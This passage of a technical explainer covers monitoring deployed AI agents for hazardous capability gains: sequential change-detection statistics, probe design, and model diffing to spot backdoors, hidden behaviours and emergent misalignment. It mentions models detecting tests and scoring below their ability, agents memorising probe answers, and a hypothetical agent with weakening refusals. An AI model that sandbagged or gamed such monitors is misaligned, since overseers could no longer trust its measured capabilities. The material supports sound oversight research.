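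With p₀ = 0.20 and p₁ = 0.35, a pass adds ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.560 and a failure adds ln(0.65/0.80) = −0.208. If the agent passes one item, fails three and passes another, S goes from 0.56 to 0.35, 0.14, 0 and 0.56. The average change per item is

before the gain: 0.20 × 0.560 − 0.80 × 0.208 = −0.054

after the gain: 0.35 × 0.560 − 0.65 × 0.208 = +0.061

The reset prevents a long run of normal results from delaying detection of a later gain. Without it, a year of such results would lower the sum to about −141. After a real gain, the sum would then need about 2,300 items, or 46 weeks, just to return to zero.

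If the company sets h at 7, S takes about 115 items (7/0.061) to reach it after a gain to 35%, which is a little over two weeks at 50 items a week. If the agent crosses the capability threshold in week 30, the alarm comes in about week 32 or 33.

A cautious lower limit on the mean time to a false alarm is e⁷, or about 1,100 items (22 weeks). If the results are independent and p₀ is exactly right, a standard approximation, (e^h − h − 1)/0.054, puts the mean at about 20,000 items, or nearly eight years. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) describes the usual practice of choosing h by simulation or approximation to give a target time. The right target depends on the consequences of false alarms and delays, which a later section covers.

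The choice of p₁ determines which gains CUSUM can detect. With these settings, S rises on average only if the pass rate is above 27%. A gain from 20% to 25% would usually go unnoticed for a long time, while a jump to 50% would raise the alarm within about 40 items. If the pass rate rose by one percentage point a week, CUSUM would raise the alarm in about week 13, when the rate had reached 33%.

An error in p₀ matters too. If the company estimated p₀ from a single run of 50 items, the standard error would be 5.7 points, so a true rate of 27% could look like 20%, and S would no longer fall between lucky runs. Running 1,000 attempts on the reference state would cost $1,250 and reduce the standard error to 1.3 points.

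### How close CUSUM comes to the best possible delay

In 1971, the mathematician Gary Lorden proposed a strict way to compare such methods. His criterion is the worst average delay in detecting a change, across every time the change could happen and every possible run of earlier results. It compares only methods whose mean time to a false alarm meets a chosen minimum. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace much of Lorden's early work on the problem to collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

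Lorden showed that CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest possible as the operator demands longer times between false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that later work proved a slightly modified version exactly optimal. For long times between false alarms, the shortest delay is approximately

ln(required mean time to a false alarm) / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily the results distinguish the new pass rate from the old. Here D is the average rise after the gain, 0.061. Because the formula uses a logarithm, doubling the required time between false alarms adds only about 11 items to the delay. These results assume that successive items are independent and that the operator knows both pass rates.

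### Page–Hinkley and e-detectors

The Page–Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM. To detect a rise, it subtracts the average so far and a small tolerance from each result, adds up the differences, and raises an alarm when the sum climbs far enough above its lowest point. If the operator fixes the average at 20% and the tolerance at 7 points, the test is almost exactly the CUSUM above on a different scale. But the usual version keeps updating the average, so it can miss a slow gain, like other monitors with a moving baseline.

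With an e-process, the operator monitors the system by placing a series of imaginary bets. The operator starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the system's pass rate is still at most 20%. In the running example, each pass multiplies the stake by 1.75 and each failure multiplies it by 0.8125. If the pass rate is 20%, the bet is fair, because 0.20 × 1.75 + 0.80 × 0.8125 = 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks it.

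A single such bet would lose most of its money during a long quiet period, as the unreset sum did. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every observation and combining the bets. With a log-scale alarm threshold of ln(1/α), the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/α. CUSUM is a special case, and a threshold of 7 gives the e⁷ limit.

This limit requires only that an unchanged system's chance of passing the next item, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 20%. The items need not be independent or equally difficult. Shin and colleagues used the method to look for improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, without assuming that its margins of victory followed any particular distribution. They set the method to average at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, and it raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron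 James had rejoined the team.

Xie recommends methods of this kind for deployed language models because successive interactions depend on one another through users' reactions, tools and retrieved documents. Xie's article reports no experiments, but Li's comparison gives some support. On the two datasets, a calibrated Page–Hinkley test raised false alarms in 8% and 3% of runs, but detected a real switch to a slightly more lenient judge in only 8% and 40%. An e-process detected the switch in 97% and 83% of runs, with false alarms in about 3%.

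### Reusing the same items

Even the weaker assumption fails if the operator uses the same 50 items every week. The agent will probably pass an item that it passed last week, so its chance of passing that item is far above 20%.

Suppose an update happens to change a few answers, so the agent passes 15 of these 50 items instead of 10, although it would still pass 20% of all possible items of this kind. If it then passes the same 15 every week, CUSUM counts them as new evidence each time and rises by about 1.1 a week. That single chance change therefore triggers a false alarm within about seven weeks.

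Scores on small fixed test sets change a lot between versions. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four families of small open-weight models, with three generations in each, on the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by 8.0 points on average between generations, compared with 2.2 expected from chance alone, and nearly half of the changes were declines. The 2.2 figure is uncertain because reusing items makes chance differences smaller than the calculation assumes, while errors shared between prompt templates make them larger.

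The remedy is to draw new items each week from a large pool. If each item costs $100 to write, a year without repeats would take 2,600 items and cost $260,000, more than a full assessment. A pool of 600 would cost $60,000, and each item would repeat about every 12 weeks.

Another problem with rotating items is that one week's may be easier than the next week's. Hospitals have the same problem when comparing surgeons, because some surgeons' patients are sicker than others'. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes how hospitals use CUSUM for these comparisons, with one score for worsening results and another for improving ones. A risk-adjusted version accounts for each patient's chance of a bad outcome.

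An operator can adjust for each item's difficulty in the same way. A rise from 20% to 35% multiplies the odds of passing (passes per failure) by 2.15. Applying the same multiple to every item gives different steps:

- For an item that the reference state passes 5% of the time, a pass adds 0.71 and a failure subtracts 0.06.
- For an item that it passes 60% of the time, a pass adds 0.24 and a failure subtracts 0.53.

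Estimating these rates roughly, with 20 attempts by the reference state at each of the 600 items, would cost $15,000.

### Comparing with the reference state each week

Stored pass rates can go out of date even though the reference state does not change. For example, a website that the items depend on may change, or a new version of a test server may make an exploit easier. To rule this out, the operator can run the reference state and the live system side by side on the same items and count only the items that one passes and the other fails. If the live system has not improved, it should be the one that passes on about half of these items.

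Running the reference state on the same items doubles the number of attempts and can also delay detection. Suppose all the items are equally hard, the live system passes 35% of them, the reference state passes 20%, and their results on each item are independent. Then only the live system would pass on 28% of the items, and only the reference state would pass on 13%. A CUSUM on these disagreements, with h still at 7, would need about 250 pairs to detect the change, or five weeks at 50 pairs a week.

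Pairing works much better if results are consistent from one attempt to the next. If the live system passes everything the reference state passes, plus another 15% of the items, every disagreement favours the live system. A CUSUM designed for disagreements this one-sided would signal after about 75 pairs, or a week and a half.

In fields such as biology, paying experts to mark the answers may cost more than running the systems. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the marking. An AI judge first predicts which version did better on each item. The method then chooses items one at a time for a person to mark, corrects the judge's errors and stops when there is enough evidence to decide whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. Its limit on wrong decisions holds no matter when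 the marking stops.

The method also has to check some items on which the judge's confidence is high. If the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right, but only the old one is, the error is nearly as large as possible. A common approach that mostly skips high-confidence items needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

### Wording that changes the answer

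An agent can also fail an item because of how the testers phrased it. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchDrift, a tool that rewrites a problem while keeping its meaning and correct answer. It may change the style, swap names, add a persona or reorganise the text. The team tried it on eight open-weight models, using 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, two of mathematics and one of general knowledge.

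Rewording questions both fixed and introduced errors. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. It answered 99.2% of the problems correctly in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Across all the models and benchmarks, the gap between these two percentages averaged 74.7 points.

That gap overstates how much an ordinary score would move, because the worst-case score counts a problem as failed if any one of its many versions fails. Still, changing only the whitespace lost 11.7% of correct answers, and breaking a problem into smaller questions lost 48.9%. An operator that tidied its prompts between two probes could therefore see a change in score that learning did not cause.

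When problems were reworded, strong models lost more correct answers than they gained, while weak models often gained more than they lost. Mistral-7B answered 9.0% of a set of hard mathematics problems correctly in the original wording but 46.6% in at least one wording. Probes for hazardous abilities usually start at a low pass rate, so testing with a single wording could miss much of what the system can already do.

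The operator should test each item in several wordings and give both versions of the system the same ones. A single rewording revealed the change on only 30% of the problems where Thakur and colleagues found one, while five revealed it on 74% and ten on 93%. Five extra wordings would raise the cost of the weekly probe from $62.50 to $375. The operator could instead test many wordings at each full assessment and keep a few for weekly use. Thakur and colleagues consider their tool better suited to periodic audits than to every test run. They used AI models to check that each rewrite kept the original meaning and did not compare those checks with human judgements.

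### When the system learns the probe

An agent that keeps learning might fail a probe item, read the error message and save a note about what went wrong. If it learned the answers to two more of the 50 fixed items each week in this way, its pass rate would rise from 20% to 36% in four weeks without any wider gain in ability. The same could happen if test sessions ended up in the training data for the next weight update.

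To prevent this, the operator runs the probe on a copy of the system with learning switched off. The copy can read the live memory store, but the operator deletes anything it writes and keeps its sessions out of the training data. The copy should also have temporary storage that lasts for one item, because the test will underestimate an agent that takes notes during long tasks if it has nowhere to put them. Most of the work is engineering, because every log, shared tool and feedback channel is a possible leak.

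The operator can check for leaks by keeping some items sealed. Suppose the live system passes 40% of 200 older items but only 20% of 200 sealed items of the same difficulty. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 20-point gap. Each check uses up the sealed items, so the operator has to write more.

### Items that are too easy or too hard

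An item that the system always passes or always fails takes up part of the budget but contributes almost nothing. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) screened 11 public benchmarks by running three models ten times on 30 items from each. It counted an item as informative if at least one model passed it between 10% and 90% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, which are widely used, only 7% to 27% of items qualified.

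The CUSUM formula gives how much unsuitable items delay detection. The table shows the approximate delay at h = 7 if the odds of passing rise by a factor of 2.15, as before.

| Pass rate of the reference state | Pass rate after the gain | Items until the alarm | Weeks at 50 items a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 1,440 | 29 |
| 5% | 10% | 320 | 6 |
| 20% | 35% | 115 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 68% | 100 | 2 |
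| 95% | 97.6% | 790 | 16 |

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends keeping only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. This is a good rule for ranking agents, but a probe for hazardous abilities also needs some tasks that the reference state almost never passes. An agent that suddenly passes several of these has probably gained a new ability.

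Testers can also divide a long attack into stages and mark each one. This takes more work, but it can reveal progress that a single pass-or-fail mark would miss, such as an agent going from two completed stages to five while still failing the whole attack. Because success at one stage depends on the stages before it, the operator should enter the whole attack into CUSUM as one result instead of entering each stage separately.

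### Keeping the test conditions fixed

The operator should keep the prompts, tools, token budget and number of attempts fixed until the next full assessment, because a better prompt or a larger budget can raise a score without any learning. However, users may find better prompts in the meantime, and the probe will miss the capabilities those prompts bring out. When the testers update their methods, they need to retest the reference state and calculate a new p₀.

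The scoring method must also stay fixed, as it does for usage data. In Li's experiments, a newer version of the AI judge raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a capability probe, a more lenient judge would make the agent look more capable. To detect such shifts, Li has the judge repeatedly score the same set of human-scored answers, so any change in its scores must come from the judge. Li needed about 200 of these answers to detect the small change reliably. In cyberattack tests, an operator can avoid the problem by using items that a program can check, such as whether the agent retrieved a hidden file.

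A model that detects a test may also score below its ability. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. Test items that closely resemble customers' real requests are harder to detect, but they take longer to write. Comparing the live system with the reference state does not solve the problem if the live system has become better at detecting tests.

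### How well cheap probes predict full results

Several studies have found that a small part of a benchmark can rank AI systems almost as well as the whole:

| Study | Size of the smaller test | Agreement with the full ranking (1 = identical order) |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) | 40 tasks, 17% of the runs | 0.99 |
| *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) | 15 tasks per benchmark, about 18% of the cost | 0.93 |
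| Ndzomga | 30% to 56% of the tasks | 0.90 or higher in most comparisons |

But an operator needs to compare one system with its own recent past, which is harder than ranking dozens of different systems. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how often a small test picks the better of two models. When the models were 2 points apart on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark, no selection of 10 items was right more than 65% of the time. With 500 items, several methods, including random selection, were right more than 90% of the time. Separating models with similar scores often took 250 items, and at that size careful selection had little advantage over random choice. These findings favour drawing a random sample from the pool each week and using CUSUM to accumulate the results.

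Small tests are much worse at predicting a model's full score than at predicting how models rank. *MINCE* (2026) reports that TinyBenchmarks, which estimates a full score from 100 items, missed the true score on the MMLU knowledge test by 0.1 to 17 points, depending on the model. For agents, Ndzomga found that the share of variation in full scores explained by a subset (R²) fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the subset had to predict results for unfamiliar scaffolding. An operator should therefore recalibrate the probe after a major change in scaffolding, and should not treat a probe score of 35% as a precise measure of how far the system is from a capability threshold. Ndzomga would still use complete benchmarks to monitor drift and examine major changes in capability.

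The choice of items also matters more as a test shrinks. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) compared five selections of items at each size. In all 18 comparisons, results varied more between the smallest selections than between selections of half the benchmark. The paper recommends rechecking a reduced test periodically as models change.

All of these studies compare part of a benchmark with the whole benchmark. A full assessment also includes long exercises, expert judgement and sometimes trials with people, so a short test could predict the benchmark score well but the assessment poorly. The evidence is more encouraging for cyberattacks than for biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that success in a simulated network attack rises fairly regularly with a model's general capability, but finds no equally good indicator among single biology tests.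 Models already score very high on biological knowledge, but the help they give people in carrying out a whole dangerous project remains low and uncertain, and has not risen steadily from one model to the next.

An operator can test its probe by running it on older models that have already had full assessments and checking whether the results agree. This avoids waiting years for more assessments of the deployed system. The most useful models for this have similar general ability but different results on hazardous tasks, since almost any probe can tell a weak model from a strong one.

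## Comparing a model's internals before and after an update

As well as running probes, an operator that has a model's weights can compare how the model represents text before and after an update, which researchers call model diffing. This could reveal a change that no probe item tests, and nobody has to mark answers.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. In SmolLM2-360M, a small open-weight model, the list has 960 numbers. A single number seldom means anything to a person, but some combinations, called features, stand for something recognisable, such as baking or a request that the model should refuse. Geometrically, an activation in this model is a point in a space with 960 dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space.

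An activation is roughly a sum of features:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature's direction and each f is how active the feature is on that token. A model can represent many more concepts than an activation has numbers, because only a few concepts matter for any one token. To list them, researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild activations from as few features as possible. The result is a dictionary of directions. For SmolLM2-360M, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) used a dictionary of 30,720 features.

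Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. To learn what the feature does, they steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model writes. They then see how the text changes.

### One dictionary for two models

Dictionaries trained separately on two models are hard to compare, because feature number 2,026 in one has no connection with number 2,026 in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method that avoids this, the crosscoder:

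1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations.
2. Convert each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths, most of them zero.
3. Rebuild each model's activation from that list, using a separate set of directions for each model.
4. Train the crosscoder to reduce the rebuilding errors, with a penalty for using many features.
5. For each feature, compare the lengths of its two directions.

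One way to express the comparison is

R = length in new model / (length in old model + length in new model)

A feature with R near 0.5 is present in both models. If R is near 1, the old model barely uses the feature, so the crosscoder marks it as new.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of 1 million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, and most of these had no clear meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tend to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to label.

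### Old features that look new

Many apparently new features come from the way the crosscoder is trained. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the penalty in step 4, which grows with the length of a feature's directions. If the old model uses a concept only weakly, the crosscoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature's direction for that model to zero, which makes the rebuild slightly worse. It can also use other dictionary entries to represent the concept in the old model. In both cases, the feature gets an R of 1 even though the old model already had the concept.

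To catch these errors, Minder and colleagues scale each supposedly new feature by the factor β that best fits the old model's activations, then do the same for the new model. The ratio β_old/β_new is near 0 if the feature is really new and near 1 if it is equally present in both models. Calculating this ratio separately for the rebuilt part of the activations and the leftover error shows which of the two mistakes occurred.

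They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original type of crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of them failed this check. They then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of the features that this version marked as exclusive to the chat model passed the check. Later work, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), has adopted the rule.

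Even the corrected dictionary was incomplete. The researchers added all its chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model, which closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full responses. Using the part of the chat activations that the dictionary had failed to rebuild instead closed slightly more. An operator who checked only the dictionary's features could therefore miss much of what an update had changed.

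### Subtracting one activation from another

A simpler method needs no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the old activations from the new at the middle layer and averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens. They used these averages to produce ranked lists of words and to steer the model.

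The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and steering made the model write about baking when asked for a joke about a barista. An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general aim of 91% of 33 fine-tunes. An agent without the results identified 39%, even with 50 prompts.

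The method works because every training example shares a theme, so the model learns to represent that theme all the time. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the general subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A product that learns from all its customers' sessions trains on a similarly broad mixture, so this method would probably not reveal CodeBot's security conversations if they were a small part of it.

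The narrow training was still readable when the comparison also included the much larger change from a base model to a chat model, which is encouraging for an operator with a fixed reference state.

### What newer methods recover

Standard crosscoders favour shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) also reserves space, and trains the crosscoder to rebuild the difference between the two models' activations as well as the activations themselves.

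*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) turns a difference in activations into a written description. It uses a network trained to describe activations well enough for a second network to rebuild them from the text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares the weights directly, finds the directions in which they changed most and converts these into words.

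| Method | Tested on | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation differences (*Narrow Finetuning*) | 33 fine-tunes of 7 models with 1 to 32 billion weights | The general aim of 91% |
| Delta-Crosscoder (Kassem and colleagues) | 10 fine-tunes of models with 1 to 9 billion weights | A feature behind the new behaviour in all 10, against 6 at most for earlier crosscoders |
| Written descriptions (Blasi Núñez and colleagues) | Fine-tunes of 4 models with 7 to 70 billion weights | The secret word that a model had learned to conceal, in most cases |
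| Weight differences (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | 12 variants of hidden behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B | A word naming the behaviour among the top ten, in 11 |

These success rates come from changes that researchers planted and could therefore recognise. The score used by Petrowitsch and colleagues requires a target word chosen in advance, which an operator looking for an unknown change does not have. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) notes that there is rarely a known correct answer to judge these methods against.

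Researchers have studied false alarms less. Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every feature reserved for differences had an R between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method correctly found no change. But a real update always changes something, and usually only one of the three top-ranked features for each fine-tune affected the behaviour.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used a harder test, in which they trained a control model for each hidden behaviour on the same prompts but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one, a method had ranked the secret trigger phrase near the top, but it ranked the phrase just as high in the control, whose training data contained the phrase many times but did not teach the behaviour. Similarly, months of security conversations could change a model's internal features related to security even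 if the model became no better at attacks.

### Gains without new features

A capability trigger can work only if changes in features track changes in ability. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same mathematical data, one by supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked solutions) and the other by reinforcement learning.

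| Version | MATH500 score | SciQ score (science questions) | Features exclusive to the trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.0% | 78.5% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.4% | 51.8% | Many |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 89.5% | Few |

A trigger that counted new features would have ranked these updates in the wrong order. Shi and colleagues used the older crosscoder with the faulty penalty, so some of the new features may be false. However, they used the same procedure on both versions.

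The researchers also identified 50 features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on questions that only it answered correctly. When they amplified these features in the original model, it answered between 21% and 38% of those questions correctly, depending on the subject. The original model already had the necessary knowledge, and training had made it more likely to use that knowledge.

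Lindsey and colleagues saw another way a model can change without adding features. A few thousand of the features shared by Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models. They suspect the fine-tuned model was using existing concepts in new ways. An operator who looked only at R would count these features as unchanged.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the strength of features in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during reinforcement learning on mathematics, using one dictionary trained on activations from the original model and its checkpoints. About ten features changed substantially, and those that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as arithmetic symbols and breaks between steps. Training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0%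 to 17.5%. Steering the original model with the strengthened features, without any training, raised the share to 19.2%.

About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. Reasoning improved more slowly, with the share of correct answers in any format rising from 30.0% to 40.8% over a further 2,000 steps. An alarm triggered by the size of the internal change would have responded mainly to the new format.

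*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample. It traces Qwen 2.5-3B's ability to call tools to a compact set of features specific to the trained model. Passing the trained model's activations through the crosscoder raised its rate of correct tool calls by 31.1 percentage points. The untrained model gained 6.8 points, with a margin of 5.0. New features can therefore accompany a new ability, but tool calling may be easier to isolate than skill at planning an attack because it requires a particular output format.

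New features can also appear when an update changes only a model's manner. In Gemma's chat version, Minder and colleagues found features for jokes, requests to rephrase a text, the length of answer a user wants, and several kinds of refusal. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

### Persona features and harmful behaviour

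In 2025, OpenAI researchers found internal features that tracked a change in behaviour. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to behave harmfully in other areas. According to Kassem and colleagues, the researchers measured how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning, then searched the roughly 1,000 that had changed most. Some of these represented personas, or kinds of character, and steering the model with them controlled the misalignment. The persona features existed in the original model but became reliably active only after fine-tuning.

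Kassem and colleagues found similar features with their own method. One was most active on harmful exchanges, including exploitative role-play and cryptocurrency speculation. Adding it to the original model caused misalignment. Another feature controlled refusals. Subtracting it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

Both features concern propensities. The original model could produce the harmful answers with steering alone, so fine-tuning had not given it that ability. An operator who saw either feature change would have good reason to check the model's safeguards, but little reason to think that a hazardous capability had increased.

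### From changed features to an alarm

A trigger based on diffing could run after each weight update:

1. Run the reference state and the updated model on the same texts, including security, biology and AI research tasks. A feature for exploiting software may never be active on ordinary web pages.
2. List the features that are new, stronger or pointing in a different direction.
3. Have a language model label each one from the texts on which it is most active.
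4. Discard changes no larger than those caused by control updates, which use similar prompts but teach nothing hazardous.
5. If a remaining feature concerns a hazardous field, run a probe in that field.

For a long series of updates, the operator needs a dictionary that stays comparable across versions. Du and colleagues build one by pooling activations from every checkpoint, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across many snapshots of a model in training. With either approach, the operator must build a new dictionary or extend the old one when another version arrives. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead start with the old model's dictionary, continue training it on the new model and see how each feature changes.

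An operator should also compare several layers, because a change can be much larger in one layer than in another. Minder and colleagues, Kassem and colleagues, and *Narrow Finetuning* all examined a middle layer. In the model that Du and colleagues studied, the largest feature change was more than four times as big at layer 27, near the output, as at layer 6.

Comparing the two versions would take a modest amount of compute. Kassem and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens. Running that many tokens through both versions of the invented company's 100-billion-weight model would take 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 7% of the compute for one weekly update. Training the crosscoder would take additional compute. Computing the average differences between the versions' internals on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts would take only 2 × 10¹⁶ operations.

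Labelling errors could cost more. Suppose each weekly update noticeably changes 200 features and the labelling model wrongly marks 1% of them as hazardous. The company would get two false flags a week, or 104 a year. Running a $500 probe for each would cost $52,000 a year, while running a full assessment for each would cost $20.8 million. At these error rates, diffing is useful for choosing what to probe, but a changed feature alone should not trigger a full assessment.

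An operator also needs the model's weights to compare its internals. A company that builds its agent on another firm's model usually cannot see the activations. If the supplier reports enough log probabilities, the company could instead use a method that compares only outputs, such as *Diff Mining* (2026), which lists the words that fine-tuning has made more likely.

### The Oxford proposal to check known mechanisms

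The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking after every update that specific safety mechanisms are still in place, rather than searching for any change. It compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected to the wheels while the engine modifies itself. If researchers had identified 50 features that implement refusal, for example, an operator could check those 50 instead of trying thousands of harmful prompts. The check might take little enough computation to run on every batch of updates, and operators could see a mechanism weakening before the model's answers changed.

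According to the proposal, the tools do not exist yet. Current methods mostly describe a fixed model, and there is no mature way to tell whether a safety feature is still intact after a million updates. The work on checkpoints and refusal features is a start, but most of it has been done on models far smaller than those in leading products.

Such a check would suit CodeBot's weakening refusals better than its growing skill at exploiting vulnerabilities. To detect growth in that skill, researchers would need to know which features produce it, and even that might not be enough. Du and colleagues found that removing a small set of arithmetic features sharply reduced a model's accuracy, but adding the same features to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. If hazardous skills work the same way, a missing feature would be good evidence that a model had lost an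 ability, but finding that a feature had strengthened would be less reliable evidence of a gain.

### Changes outside the weights

Like log-probability tracking, diffing the bare model misses changes outside the weights, such as a new tool or the invented company's week-30 procedure. An operator could instead run one model on the same security tasks with and without the saved entry, then subtract one set of activations from the other. But any entry the model reads shifts its activations, so the operator would also need to measure the shift from harmless entries of similar length.

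For a single suspicious entry, running the $500 probe with and without it measures the gain directly and is easier to interpret than comparing activations. Comparing activations would make more sense for sorting hundreds of entries, so that testers could start with those that affect security features most.

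## Sudden capability jumps

A fixed schedule or a compute total gives an operator time to react only if ability grows gradually, and some abilities appear abruptly. If an agent fails every long cyberattack exercise in March and completes half of them in April, there are three possible explanations:

- The agent's skill rose steadily, but the test gave no credit until the skill was almost complete.
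- Training changed the model abruptly.
- The agent gained a missing piece, such as a tool or a saved procedure, that completed a chain of abilities it already had.

Better scoring can reveal a steady rise in skill long before the original score jumps. It helps less when a skill changes abruptly during training, and a deployed system can gain the missing piece of a skill from a single saved note.

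### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the attack with probability p²⁰. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate that success falls to 50% at a task length of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Task length at 50% success |
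|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | About 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | About 7 steps |
| 97% | 54% | About 23 steps |

If the success rate on each step of an attack rises by one percentage point a month, the success rate for the whole attack rises by 11 points in the first ten months and by 42 points in the next seven. An operator who scores only complete attacks sees a jump, while one who scores each step sees the same small rise every month.

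Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. They sometimes correct their mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the formula predicts. But Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors once their context contains earlier errors, though models that reason before answering largely avoided this. When given the plan and all the facts for a simple running sum, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

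The gap can be much larger. In *h1* (2025), a model trained on single school mathematics problems solved 86.8% of them. The formula predicts that it would solve 57% of chains of four such problems, but it solved only 6.7%. Long tasks therefore need abilities that single steps don't test, so a probe should include chains of five or ten steps as well as single steps and whole attacks.

### The debate over emergent abilities

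In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric, a view that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls the "mirage" hypothesis. As with the 20 steps, if a test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, a steady fall in errors per digit can look like a sudden ability to add. But some jumps remained under smoother metrics.

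*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the claim that sudden jumps come from right-or-wrong scoring. It scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and by a measure of its prediction error. Both measures still improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, and that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters in practice. An attacker who completes 19 of 20 steps may get nothing, so an operator can't tell from a smooth curve for single steps alone when attacks will start to succeed.

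Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that accepts part of both views. They made 80 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset the last layer of each, and trained the copies on a mixture of news text and questions from the MMLU knowledge test. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring at least 25%, which is the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored about 25% or higher.

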